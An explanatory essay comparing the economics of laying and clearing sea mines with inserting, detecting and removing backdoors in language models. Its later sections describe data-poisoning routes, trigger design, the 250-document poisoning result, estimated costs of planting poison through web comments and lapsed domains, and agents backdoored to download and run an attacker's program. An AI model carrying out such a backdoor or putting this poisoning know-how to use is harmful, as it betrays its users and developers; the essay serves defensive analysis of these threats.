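# Laying and clearing mines compared with inserting and removing backdoors in AI models

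## What are a sea mine and a model backdoor, and what is being compared?

A sea mine is an explosive device left in the water to damage or sink a passing ship or submarine. By a commonly repeated estimate, removing a mine costs 10 to 200 times as much as making and laying it (the cost ratio), and clearing a minefield can take up to 200 times as long as laying it. Both figures need checking against real minefields before anyone relies on them.

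People who work on AI security face a problem that looks similar. An attacker can train a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, into a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots), so that the model works normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. Recent experiments suggest that inserting a backdoor takes few resources, while finding it, removing it and showing that it is gone all seem hard. The question is whether the gap between inserting and removing backdoors is as wide as the gap between laying and clearing mines, and whether it has the same causes.

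### How a mine waits and fires

Mines differ mainly in what sets them off. MCDOA's *Development of Minewarfare*, a page from an association of British minewarfare and clearance diving officers, gives the usual division. Contact mines fire when a ship touches them, while influence mines fire when they sense some effect of a ship nearby.

Contact mines are the older design. The U.S. Navy's *Mine Warfare* (1996), a manual for commanders and their staff, describes several mechanisms, of which the chemical horn is typical. When a hull strikes the mine, it breaks a vial inside the horn. Liquid from the vial runs between the electrodes of a battery, which then powers the firing circuit.

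An influence mine detects a ship from a distance. A steel ship disturbs the earth's magnetic field, its engines and propeller make noise, and its moving hull lowers the pressure in the water below. These effects make up the ship's signature. The mine's sensors register one or more of them and pass a signal to the fuze, the part that controls when the mine fires. The fuze sets off the charge only if the signal is strong and long enough to have come from the kind of ship the minelayer is targeting. Some mines combine sensors, so that a magnetic signal and an acoustic one must both arrive within a set period.

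Minelayers can also set the fuze to delay firing. A ship counter keeps the mine from firing until its sensors have registered a preset number of ships, so a channel that five ships have crossed safely may still contain a mine that will fire on the sixth. An arming delay keeps the mine inert after laying, commonly for several minutes to a year. Some mines also go dormant for a while after each count, which stops a minesweeper from running the counter down in a single pass.

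### Sweeping and hunting

Navies clear mines by sweeping or by hunting. Sweeping targets all the mines in a strip of water at once, without first locating each one. In mechanical sweeping, a ship or helicopter tows a wire that cuts the cables of moored mines, which then float up for disposal. In influence sweeping, the ship or helicopter tows gear that imitates a ship's magnetic field or noise to set off mines at a safe distance.

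An influence sweep has to produce a signal that triggers the mine's fuze, and the U.S. Navy describes two approaches. If analysts have studied the type of mine, crews can transmit whatever signal sets it off, even one that resembles no real ship. Otherwise they can imitate the ships expected in the channel, which sweeps the mines that threaten those ships but may leave others in place. Ship counters slow both approaches because crews must sweep the same water repeatedly. Pressure mines were even harder to sweep. In 1996 the Navy had no gear that could imitate the pressure signature of a moving hull, so crews had to hunt the mines or send a "guinea pig" ship, packed with flotation material, to absorb the explosions.

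Hunting means finding mines one at a time. A sonar operator detects an object, examines it at higher resolution to judge whether it resembles a mine, and plots its position. A diver or a remotely operated vehicle with a camera then identifies it, and the crew destroys, disables or removes it. The manual also calls for a diver or vehicle to go back and check, because setting off a disposal charge does not prove that the mine is out of action.

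Fuze settings hardly matter in hunting, because ship counts, arming delays and sensitivity don't affect sonar. Hunting is the safest and most effective way to deal with modern influence mines, according to the National Research Council's *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000). But it depends on how visible the mine is. Mud can bury a mine, a coating can deaden its echo, and rocks and rubbish on the seabed can look much like one. Commander Herman Lammers, director of NATO's mine warfare centre, said in Marine Technology News' *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges*, "The more objects you detect, the more time you need." Minelayers exploit this by scattering decoys, which can be as simple as empty barrels.

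### How a backdoor gets into a model

The core of a language model is a set of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which determine what the model does with any text it receives. A training program, not a person, sets these weights. It gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with what actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining, the long first stage, repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, a shorter stage that follows, developers use a smaller set of chosen examples to turn the model into, for example, an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

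Training examples shape a model's weights, so an attacker can plant a behaviour by adding or altering examples, which is called data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) consider how an attacker might alter web pages that developers later collect for pretraining, or infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues regard tampering with the web as practical, and note that researchers have studied the contractor route less.

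In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained a family of French and English models and poisoned them with a harmless backdoor so that other researchers could practise on them. They embedded a fixed sequence of three Latin words in natural English text and followed it with a continuation in German. After training, they tested the models on text containing the Latin words, using 1,000 documents the models had never seen. The smallest model switched to German 89.6% of the time and the largest 99.0%. The Latin words are the trigger, the condition that switches the backdoor on. The percentages are attack success rates, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's behaviour.

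An attacker also needs the backdoor to stay inactive when the trigger is absent. Souly and colleagues ran a similar English-to-German experiment on a different model. They checked whether the model stayed in English when the trigger was absent and when the text contained a similar but distinct phrase. Their backdoors passed both checks. An evaluator who gave such a model ordinary English text would see nothing wrong.

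A poisoned behaviour is any behaviour planted through tampered training data, with or without a trigger. Godey and colleagues also put 130 entries of invented facts into their training data, with no trigger attached. A model that repeats one of those facts has a poisoned behaviour but not a backdoor. Anyone who asks about the subject may get the false answer, so a tester is more likely to find it by chance than if it depended on a secret phrase.

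Microsoft, in a post announcing a scanner for backdoored models, points out that "benign failures" in building a model can also produce behaviour that appears normal in most cases but changes under specific conditions. Such an accidental flaw may do as much harm as a backdoor, but nobody chose the condition that triggers it to escape notice.

The backdoors discussed here also differ from malicious code in a model file, which can run on the user's computer as soon as someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against such code. They have nothing to detect in these backdoors, which consist of changes to the same weights that do the model's normal work and add no code.

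### Which part corresponds to which

The two devices line up fairly well on paper.

| Sea mine | Backdoored model |
|---|---|
| Explosive charge | The attacker's chosen behaviour |
| Fuze setting | Trigger |
| Signature of a passing ship | Input that contains the trigger |
| Ship counter or arming delay | A condition that ordinary use rarely meets |
| Influence sweeping | Trying many inputs to set the backdoor off |
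| Hunting | Inspecting the weights |

The closest parallel is between a mine's fuze and a backdoor's trigger. A minelayer decides how closely a ship must match the target signature. A trigger also has a tolerance, although the attacker may not control it well. Microsoft found that fragments and corrupted versions of a trigger could often activate the backdoor, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) was enough. The lookalike phrases that Souly and colleagues tried mostly did not have this effect, so the tolerance evidently depends on the backdoor and on what counts as a near miss.

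The tolerance greatly affects how long a search takes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example in which the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", which the model breaks into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. There are 49,152⁴, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁸, possible four-token sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take roughly 185,000 years. If any one of the four tokens were enough on its own, the search would take at most 49,152 tries.

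A model backdoor has no exact equivalent of the ship counter. Running a model does not normally change its weights, so the weights cannot count past users. The whole condition has to be present in what the model is processing at that moment. But an attacker can pick a condition that testers are unlikely to meet, such as an odd phrase or a date that has not arrived yet. As with a ship counter, a long run of uneventful tests is then weak evidence that nothing is there.

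Trying inputs on a model resembles sweeping for mines, and it offers the same choice between two approaches. A tester who knows what backdoors usually look like can search for their typical effects, and one who does not can at least try the requests that real users will send. Sweeping finds and removes a mine by making it explode, but triggering a backdoor only finds it, because the backdoor remains in the model.

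Inspecting a model's weights corresponds to minehunting because the inspector does not have to satisfy the trigger. Khilar's method compares the suspect model with a reference model, an earlier or separately trained version that the inspector believes to be clean. If W is a block of weights in the suspect model and W_ref is the same block in the reference, the difference ΔW = W − W_ref is what the later training changed. The method scores how strongly that difference acts on each token in the vocabulary.

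The raw scores are nearly useless because any two fine-tunes of the same model tend to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore measures how far each score is above the average for a handful of clean fine-tunes. In the "Quartz ledger:" example, this correction ranked the token "ledger" first, without anyone having to run the suspect model. Minehunters use a reference in a similar way. The National Research Council describes surveys of shipping routes in peacetime, which let crews in wartime look only for what has changed.

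Mines and backdoors are less alike once they have been found. A crew that has found a mine can blow it up where it lies. But when Khilar reset every weight that the method had scanned to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scanned weights carried a trace of the trigger, but the backdoor did not depend on them. Khilar's experiments show that finding a backdoor and removing it can be separate jobs, though they used small models and an artificial task, so they do not establish that larger models behave the same way.

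### What a comparison of costs has to count

For the analogy about cost to hold, the ratio of removal cost to placement cost should be similar for mines and backdoors, and for the same reasons. The National Research Council attributes the imbalance at sea to mines being small, easy to conceal and possible to lay from nearly any platform, while hunting them often takes complex and expensive equipment. Concealment and a large area to search have plausible counterparts in a model, but physical danger does not, because a minesweeper can sink while a test on an isolated computer endangers nobody. If models had the same ratio of 100 for different reasons, the navies' experience of bringing costs down would still be of little use.

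Clearing covers three stages: search, removal and verification. For a model, search means detection, or establishing that the model contains a backdoor, even if nobody recovers the trigger. Detectors can miss backdoors and can also raise false alarms. The false positive rate is the share of clean models or inputs that a detector flags, and each false alarm takes time to investigate, as does a barrel on the seabed that is mistaken for a mine. Removal means changing the model so that the backdoor no longer works.

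Verification means showing that removal succeeded. This is straightforward if the tester has the trigger and can measure the attack success rate again. Without the trigger, the tester can only estimate the residual risk, the chance that something dangerous remains after clearing. Navies also accept some residual risk. In the mission statement that the National Research Council reproduces for American mine-clearing forces, the goal is the most usable water in the least time, with the least residual threat to passing ships and minimal risk to the clearing force. Certainty is not required. A fair comparison has to hold the residual risk at a similar level for mines and backdoors, since clearing either is easy if a poor result is acceptable.

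The comparison counts time, skill and access as well as money, for both attacker and defender. Insertion covers everything an attacker does to get a backdoor into a model, including gaining access to the training data or the weights, which may take more money, time or skill than making the poisoned examples. Defenders need access too. Microsoft's scanner requires the model's files, so it cannot examine a model that a company offers only through an online interface, and Khilar's method needs a trusted reference as well as the suspect weights.

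The comparison should include any performance lost in removing a backdoor, because removal changes the weights that do the model's useful work, and a model that is safe but noticeably less capable is worth less to its owner. A scanner, like a minehunting ship, can do more than one job, so the cost of clearing a single backdoor depends partly on how many other models the same scanner will check.

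## How much more does it cost to clear mines than to lay them?

Sources usually put the cost of making and laying a mine at 0.5% to 10% of the cost of removing it, which would make clearing a mine 10 to 200 times as expensive as laying it. They normally give the 200-fold figure for time in the same sentence.

No original naval source has been found for either figure. Both appear in online reference articles, often in identical wording. The nearest footnote cites a 2009 news item about the Swedish navy finding German mines from the Second World War. That footnote is attached to the next statement, that some wartime minefields still exist because they are too extensive and expensive to clear, and is not evidence for a ratio.

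Naval writers agree that mines cost less to lay than to clear. The U.S. Naval Institute (1962) published the view that a nation laying mines gains benefits "all out of proportion to the time and money invested". The U.S. Navy's mine warfare plan, which the National Academies quote, calls the sea mine "exceptionally powerful and cost effective". Neither statement includes a figure.

Very similar numbers appear in writing about land mines. Fourmilab, a personal website, mentions "a factor of 100 or 200" between the cost of laying a land mine and the cost of removing one. *Land Mines Weighing the Cost*, a magazine article, repeats an estimate by deminers that clearing a mine takes a hundred times as long as planting it. Someone may have applied these figures to sea mines, though no document shows this. Until a better source appears, the range of 10 to 200 is a rough guess of unknown origin,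 and real minefields are a better guide.

### Clearing, damage and delay

Writers on mine warfare compare the cost of laying mines with the cost of clearing them, the damage they do, or the trade they hold up. These comparisons give very different numbers, and only the comparison with clearing is relevant to the cost of removing a backdoor.

The most striking ratios compare the cost of mines with the damage they do. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi mines badly damaged two American warships, the USS Princeton and the USS Tripoli. *Navy Mine Warfare* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, puts the combined damage at about $21.6 million and the cost of the two mines at $10,000 and about $1,500. The damage was therefore nearly 1,900 times the cost of the mines. But this ratio counts only two mines that damaged a ship and leaves out every mine that didn't.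 It also covers the cost of repairing ships, not of clearing a minefield. The equivalent of this damage for a model would be the harm a backdoor does when someone triggers it.

StrategyPage (2015), a military news site, makes a similar comparison in lives lost. It reports that in the war against Japan, mines sank 3,500 tons of shipping for each American killed, while torpedo attacks sank 560 tons for each submariner lost. This is a good argument for laying mines, but it doesn't show how hard they are to clear.

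The cost of delay can look just as dramatic. *Psychological Aspects of Mine Warfare* (Greer and Bartholomew, 1982) describes how American aircraft dropped 36 mines in the North Vietnamese harbour of Haiphong in May 1972. Shipping stopped, and the port stayed closed for 300 days. The value of the lost trade depends mainly on how busy the port is, so the same mines would have caused a much smaller loss in a fishing harbour.

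Even the cost of clearing mines depends on which expenses are counted. In 1996 the U.S. Navy was spending about $1.5 billion on 12 coastal minehunting ships, or $125 million each, and GAO expected each ship to cost another $3.6 million a year to run. Running one ship for a year would cost as much as 360 mines at $10,000 each. The Navy pays these costs whether or not an enemy lays any mines. The ratio of clearing costs to laying costs is enormous if they are all charged to a single operation, but modest if only that operation's fuel and wages are counted.

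### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The most recent large clearance took place in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet from the Persian Gulf, during the 2026 war with Iran. CNN reported on 10 March, citing unnamed sources, that Iran had begun laying mines there. On 11 April two American destroyers began what the military called setting conditions for clearing them. The suspected mines lay in the Traffic Separation Scheme, the pair of lanes merchant ships normally use.

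On 26 June the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, estimated that the shipping lanes in the Strait of Hormuz held about 80 mines. Bloomberg's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes* (2026) reported that clearing them was generally expected to take weeks. An interim peace deal had made Iran responsible for removing the mines, but it was unclear how much it had done. In late August Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, announced that American divers, special forces and aircraft had cleared the lanes.

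Kazianis (2026) points out in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* that Cooper did not say how many mines had been removed. Without that count, nobody outside the operation can work out a cost per mine. The extent of the clearance was also in doubt. President Donald Trump had said no mines remained in the strait's international waters, but Cooper spoke only of the lanes. Iran's deputy foreign minister said only Iran knew where the mines were.

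*U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the Joint Maritime Information Center was still warning merchant ships of a risk from drifting or uncharted mines in and near the shipping lanes. The centre said surveying and clearing were continuing throughout the strait and kept its overall threat level at "severe". An unidentified projectile had hit a tanker the same week, so mines were probably not the only reason for that rating.

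Whether these events support the claim that clearing takes 200 times as long as laying depends on how quickly Iran laid the mines. The period from 11 April to 27 August is 138 days, so for the ratio to reach 200, Iran would have had to lay all its mines in less than 17 hours. That is possible, since crews can lay a minefield in hours. But if Iran spread the work over the 32 days between the first report and the start of clearing, the ratio falls to about four. The 138 days also included a blockade and peace negotiations, so they are a better measure of how long the lanes stayed dangerous than of how much work the clearance crews did.

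The mines' effect on trade is also hard to isolate. An average of about 138 ships a day passed through the strait in 2025, while American forces helped only 37 through on 25 and 26 August combined. Yet in late June, with the suspected mines still in the lanes, exports from the region had recovered to about 80% of their pre-war level. Ships could use two other channels, one close to Oman and one nearer Iran. The mines alone therefore can't explain all the lost traffic.

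The lanes may not stay clear either. Within days of Cooper's announcement, American forces struck two Iranian launchers that Central Command said were about to fire rockets carrying sea mines. Stephen N R (2026) notes in *US cleared Hormuz mines* that the New York Times could not confirm this account, although Iran had reportedly displayed such a rocket during exercises in 2025. The rocket carried one small, free-floating mine. Such a mine probably wouldn't sink a modern tanker, but it could drift into a lane that crews had already searched, forcing them to search it again.

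### The North Sea barrage of 1918

An older case seems to contradict the 200-fold figure. Late in the First World War, American and British ships took five months to lay about 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway to obstruct German submarines. By the usual account, 82 ships then cleared the mines in another five months, which would make the time ratio about one.

Naval records support the dates but differ from the rest of the account. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Northern Barrage*, an official American history from 1920, says the Americans laid 56,611 mines and the British 13,652. Each navy agreed to clear its own mines. The Command's *Sweeping the Northern Barrage* says the American operation used 84 vessels and ran from 29 April to 30 September 1919. It destroyed only 20,711 mines, or about 37% of the number the Americans had laid.

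The usual account leaves out the British effort. The Wartime Memories Project, a history website, lists 421 vessels and about 15,600 men for Royal Navy minesweeping between April and November 1919. Those figures may well include work outside the barrage, but they suggest that 82 ships is far too low for the whole job.

Nearly 36,000 American mines were gone before the sweepers could destroy them. Many had exploded soon after laying, and others had broken loose and drifted, some as far as the Norwegian coast. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Summary of United States Minesweeping Operations in the North Sea Barrage* lists the share of each group still in place after a year, which ranges from 25% to about 45%. Each percentage is the number of mines destroyed divided by the number laid. It is accurate only if the sweepers missed nothing, so these figures can't show that the field was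 clear.

American ships laid about 400 mines a day between June and October 1918, and the sweepers destroyed about 135 a day the following summer. By this rough measure, destroying a mine took three times as long as laying one. The comparison ignores any difference in the number of ships and men at work.

It also leaves out the preparation. The American mine had a long antenna that set off the charge when even a nail-sized piece of iron or steel touched it, and no one had worked out how to sweep such a mine. In December 1918 two wooden fishing boats, with their metal parts covered, crossed the field and set off six mines. That winter the Navy also tested an electrical device, suggested by junior officer D. A. Nichols, that kept the mines from firing when a steel hull touched them. Counting from the fishing boats' trial, the clearance took nine months. It killed eleven men and damaged or destroyed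 23 ships.

The Americans were sweeping their own minefield and had charts of each line's position and depth. Without these advantages, the work would have taken far longer. The rate of sweeping roughly tripled in July, when a separate squadron began marking the lines with buoys and the sweepers ran along the lines instead of across them. Researchers who plant a backdoor in their own model, as Godey and colleagues did, have a similar advantage because they know the trigger.

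The minefield was also dense. It covered more than 6,000 square miles and averaged nearly 12 mines per square mile, with far more along the mine lines. In the Hormuz lanes, 80 mines would average 1.25 per square nautical mile.

### Why sparse minefields have the worst ratios

Density matters because crews must search the whole area, including the parts with no mines. Naval Mine Warfare's *80 Sea Mines Could Take Months to Clear*, an article on a specialist website, works through the search for Hormuz. The two lanes are each about 16 nautical miles long and 2 wide, so they cover 64 square nautical miles together. An underwater vehicle whose sonar covers a strip 80 metres wide, or 0.043 nautical miles, would have to travel 64 ÷ 0.043, or about 1,500 nautical miles, to search them once.

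At an assumed speed of four knots, one vehicle would need about 15 days to cover the 1,500 nautical miles without stopping. In practice it has to come back for new batteries, and analysts have to go through its data. Naval Mine Warfare allows at least four to five weeks for the search, even if it finds no mines. Crews would have to cover the same distance whether there were 80 mines or one.

A simple formula separates the cost of searching from the cost of dealing with each mine. Let A be the area, N the number of mines in it, *a* the cost of searching one unit of area, *b* the cost of disposing of one mine, and *c* the cost of laying one. Clearing the field costs *a*A + *b*N, and laying it costs *c*N. Dividing the first by the second gives:

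**cost ratio = (*a*A/N + *b*) / *c***

The search cost is divided among all N mines, so the ratio falls towards *b*/*c* as N grows and can rise without limit when N is small.

The table applies the formula to the Hormuz lanes, which cover 64 square nautical miles. The prices are invented for illustration: $100,000 to search a square nautical mile, $50,000 to dispose of a mine and $10,000 to lay one.

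| Mines in the area | Search cost per mine | Cost ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | $6,400 | 5.6 |
| 128 | $50,000 | 10 |
| 80 | $80,000 | 13 |
| 8 | $800,000 | 85 |
| 3 | $2,133,000 | 218 |
| 1 | $6,400,000 | 645 |

Changing only the number of mines, with the same crew, equipment and type of mine, moves the cost ratio here across the whole range from 10 to 200. A single cost ratio therefore means little without the density of mines.

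Time estimates for Hormuz follow the same pattern. Naval Mine Warfare cites reports that clearing 80 mines could take around two months. If the search takes four and a half weeks of that, about half the time doesn't depend on the number of mines, and the rest comes to roughly a third of a day per mine. By these rough figures, clearing a single mine would take about 32 days, more than 40 times the average of three quarters of a day per mine when clearing 80.

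The formula leaves out two costs that make sparse minefields even more expensive to clear compared with laying them. One is the cost of false alarms from lost anchors, shipping containers and fishing gear. If there are F false alarms and each costs *d* to rule out, clearing costs *d*F more, however few mines there are. The National Academies note that on a rough, cluttered seabed an enemy can create a highly effective minefield with only a few mines.

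Repeated searches add another cost. Suppose each pass finds 80% of the mines still present. One pass over 80 mines leaves about 16, a second leaves about three, and a third leaves a little under one on average. Each pass costs another *a*A, so going from about three remaining mines to under one costs as much as the first search. This calculation is optimistic, because mud that hides a mine from one pass may hide it from every pass.

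The bottom of the table is worrying for someone trying to clear a model, because an attacker may need only one backdoor and the model's owner may have to examine the whole model to find it. However, a model may not have anything like an area, since a backdoor has no fixed place in the weights and a good detection method might not have to search them piece by piece. If such a method made *a* very small, even a single backdoor could be cheap to find.

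### Land mines and empty ground

The best-known figures for land mines are $3 to buy one and $300 to $1,000 to remove it, which means removal costs 100 to 333 times as much, but these figures aren't reliable as a general rule. *Land Mines Weighing the Cost* gives a price of $3 to $15 and a removal cost of up to $1,000. Fourmilab gives $500 to $1,000 for removal, with the highest costs in Cambodia, where many mines lie in flooded rice paddies.

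Other reported removal costs are much lower. According to StrategyPage (2001), Kuwait paid about $800 million to clear five million Iraqi mines, or $160 each. In Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia, where local deminers earned little, the cost could be well under $20 per mine. The ratio of removal cost to mine price runs from about 1 to more than 300, depending on which figures are used. These popular accounts can't establish the true cost, but they show that the usual ratio means little unless the place and the deminers' wages are specified.

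Wages explain part of the spread. Kuwait hired mainly Western companies, and most of the money went on their payroll. Mine density probably explains some of it too, since a country with five million mines to clear can divide the cost of searching among more of them.

Cost per square metre would be a fairer measure of deminers' efficiency than cost per mine, because most of the ground they search has no mines in it. Suppose villagers avoid 100 hectares of farmland because they think it is mined. Searching all of it at an assumed $1 per square metre costs $1 million. If the deminers find 20 mines, each costs $50,000 to remove, but if they find two, each costs $500,000, although the deminers did the same work.

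Demining organisations reduce costs by narrowing down the area to be cleared before they begin full clearance, a process called land release. Surveyors talk to residents, study records of fighting and accidents, and exclude any ground where they find no evidence of mines. They then use detectors, dogs or machines on parts of the remaining ground to find the edges of the mined area. Deminers search only the ground that is left, metre by metre.

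In the same example, suppose a survey costs $100,000 and narrows the suspected 100 hectares to five. Clearing those five costs $50,000, so the total falls from $1 million to $150,000, and the cost of each of the 20 mines falls from $50,000 to $7,500. The saving comes from not searching empty ground rather than from a cheaper way to dig up mines. In exchange, the farmers accept some residual risk on land that deminers never fully searched. American forces made a comparable choice at Hormuz by concentrating on the shipping lanes instead of the whole strait.

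### Minefields that work by fear

Even if there are no mines, the formula gives a search cost of *a*A. A false report of a minefield, which costs almost nothing to spread, can therefore be expensive for anyone who believes it.

Greer and Bartholomew, writing for the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, argue that most of a minefield's effect comes from fear. In October 1943 a single American bomber dropped three mines in Haiphong, then a port used by Japan, and one of them sank a freighter. The next month another bomber dropped three more, one of which sank a second freighter. A convoy of ten Japanese ships then refused to enter the harbour, and American forces sank six of them as they sailed elsewhere. After a mine sank one more small vessel, the port closed to steel-hulled ships for the rest of the war, although at most three mines remained.

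Greer and Bartholomew have little doubt that the Japanese exaggerated the danger, though they concede that nobody knows what the Japanese estimate was. But three of the six mines had already sunk ships, so it was reasonable to keep other ships away, which weakens the example.

The psychological argument is that a commander facing a minefield has to decide without knowing the true threat, and may lose a ship if the decision is wrong. Greer and Bartholomew cite an experiment in which people acting as sentries judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. Those told to expect enemy bombers tended to overrate the threat, while those who expected scout planes tended to underrate it. In other experiments, people who never learned whether their guesses were right increasingly made all-or-nothing judgements. None of these studies involved mines, so their results may not apply to naval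 officers.

Sweeping may not reassure anyone at first, because after one explosion a crew knows that mines are present but almost nothing about how many are left. The owner of an AI model could face the same uncertainty after a tester finds one backdoor, especially if the tester doesn't know how many the attacker planted.

Greer and Bartholomew recommend making the danger obvious when the aim is to deter. They say aircraft should lay the mines in daylight, the government should announce it, and one or two mines should explode early as proof. An attacker using a backdoor would normally want to keep it secret, because a developer who learns of it may withdraw the model. But someone who only wanted to keep a model out of use could falsely claim to have planted a backdoor, and the developer would have to decide whether to pay for a search.

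Fear of mines has less effect on people who have no alternative. Japanese ships went around American minefields until 1945, when American forces mined the waters around Japan so thoroughly that no safe routes were left. With the country facing starvation, the ships began sailing straight through the minefields and took heavy losses. The Americans responded by making new mines less sensitive, so that each would fire only when a ship was close enough to sink.

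## How cheap is it to put a backdoor into a model?

An attacker who already has access to the training data or the weights can insert a backdoor very cheaply. In published experiments, 250 documents were enough to backdoor a language model with 13 billion weights, but the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish. When other researchers tried to make a model run an attacker's command, 250 documents had no effect. In another published experiment, a backdoor in a smaller model that reads images cost less than $30 in AI fees. These figures exclude the cost of getting poisoned text into a developer's training data or getting anyone to use an altered model.

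Attackers have three main routes, and each needs a different kind of access. Anyone can post text on the public web and hope that a developer collects it for pretraining. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, because the attacker has to work for a supplier or contribute to a dataset that the developer uses. An attacker can also download a model with public weights, add a backdoor and publish the altered copy. This needs no access to anyone's training, but the victim has to choose that copy.

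### 250 documents at every size

The best-known figure comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and learned from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. The researchers used eight combinations of model and dataset size, mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, and trained each version three times.

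The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the effect by the increase in perplexity, a score of how unpredictable text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens the smallest model normally trained on, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion in the largest training set. The backdoor still worked even though the share fell more than twentyfold.

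In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models would be harder to backdoor, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. The table shows how much the two rules differ, assuming 1,680 tokens per document.

| Size of training set | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Documents that worked |
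|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 250 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 6 million | Not tested |

If the number of poisoned documents needed is fixed, the attacker's work stays the same as the training set grows, while a developer looking for the poison has more clean text to search. In the minefield formula, the area *A* grows while the number of mines *N* and the cost of laying each one *c* stay constant, so the cost ratio rises. The smallest model's training set had one poisoned document for every 48 million tokens, and the largest had one for every billion tokens. A bigger training set also draws on more of the web, which gives the attacker more places to put poisoned text.

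Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern with the backdoor that switches from English to German. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and resumed its training from the halfway point with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. But the model needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers put more of them in each batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the weights.

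These experiments establish the rule only for simple behaviours in fairly small models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the results don't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data.

### Getting poison into the training set

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, but an outsider would have to get them there through the web. Researchers have tried to estimate what that would take.

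The most quoted price is $60 a year. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that this could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets that list the web addresses of captioned images. Some of the domain names had lapsed, and whoever bought one could change what later users downloaded. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images, so the price is roughly 0.15 cents per image per year.

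Carlini and colleagues altered 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and did not poison the public datasets. The model they trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time, which is a poisoned behaviour rather than a backdoor.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, still gives the $60 figure, but it is best treated as a past price. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied, six datasets adopted checks that let users confirm that an image hasn't changed. Three large collections released later came without such checks, so the weakness didn't disappear altogether.

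For text, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a training set. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages sampled. Of the simulated comments, 71.9% survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to discard poor material. Multiplying the three percentages gives 0.13%.

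At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments, so by the same figures the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments.

This estimate probably makes the attack look too easy. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters and, to avoid harming real websites, posted only to their own test sites. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish of the kind Souly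 and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of false claims survived.

### Does the backdoor survive later training?

Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish at the end of pretraining, but developers normally train a model further before releasing it. When the researchers continued to train Pythia on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, and they couldn't explain why.

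They also imitated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This cut the attack success rate to almost zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. The test somewhat favoured the defender, because the examples directly opposed the behaviour the attacker had planted. Even so, Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that works from start to finish.

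Other results are mixed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an experiment by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with four aims. The attacks that caused gibberish, false beliefs and leaks of the user's prompt all persisted measurably through later training, but a backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests did not persist as strongly. Backdoors did survive safety training in the Sleeper Agents study, but the researchers had inserted them after pretraining.

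Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data to make models favour one company over a rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, this raised the preference for the chosen company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of that increase remained after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data.

### Making an agent run a command

The strongest evidence that a harmful backdoor can survive later training comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch and then turned each into an agent, a model that issues commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, aiming to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

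With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. Its average rate on a single try was 50.9%. Larger models were more vulnerable. The 32-try figure was 51.9% for the agent with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for the one with 600 million.

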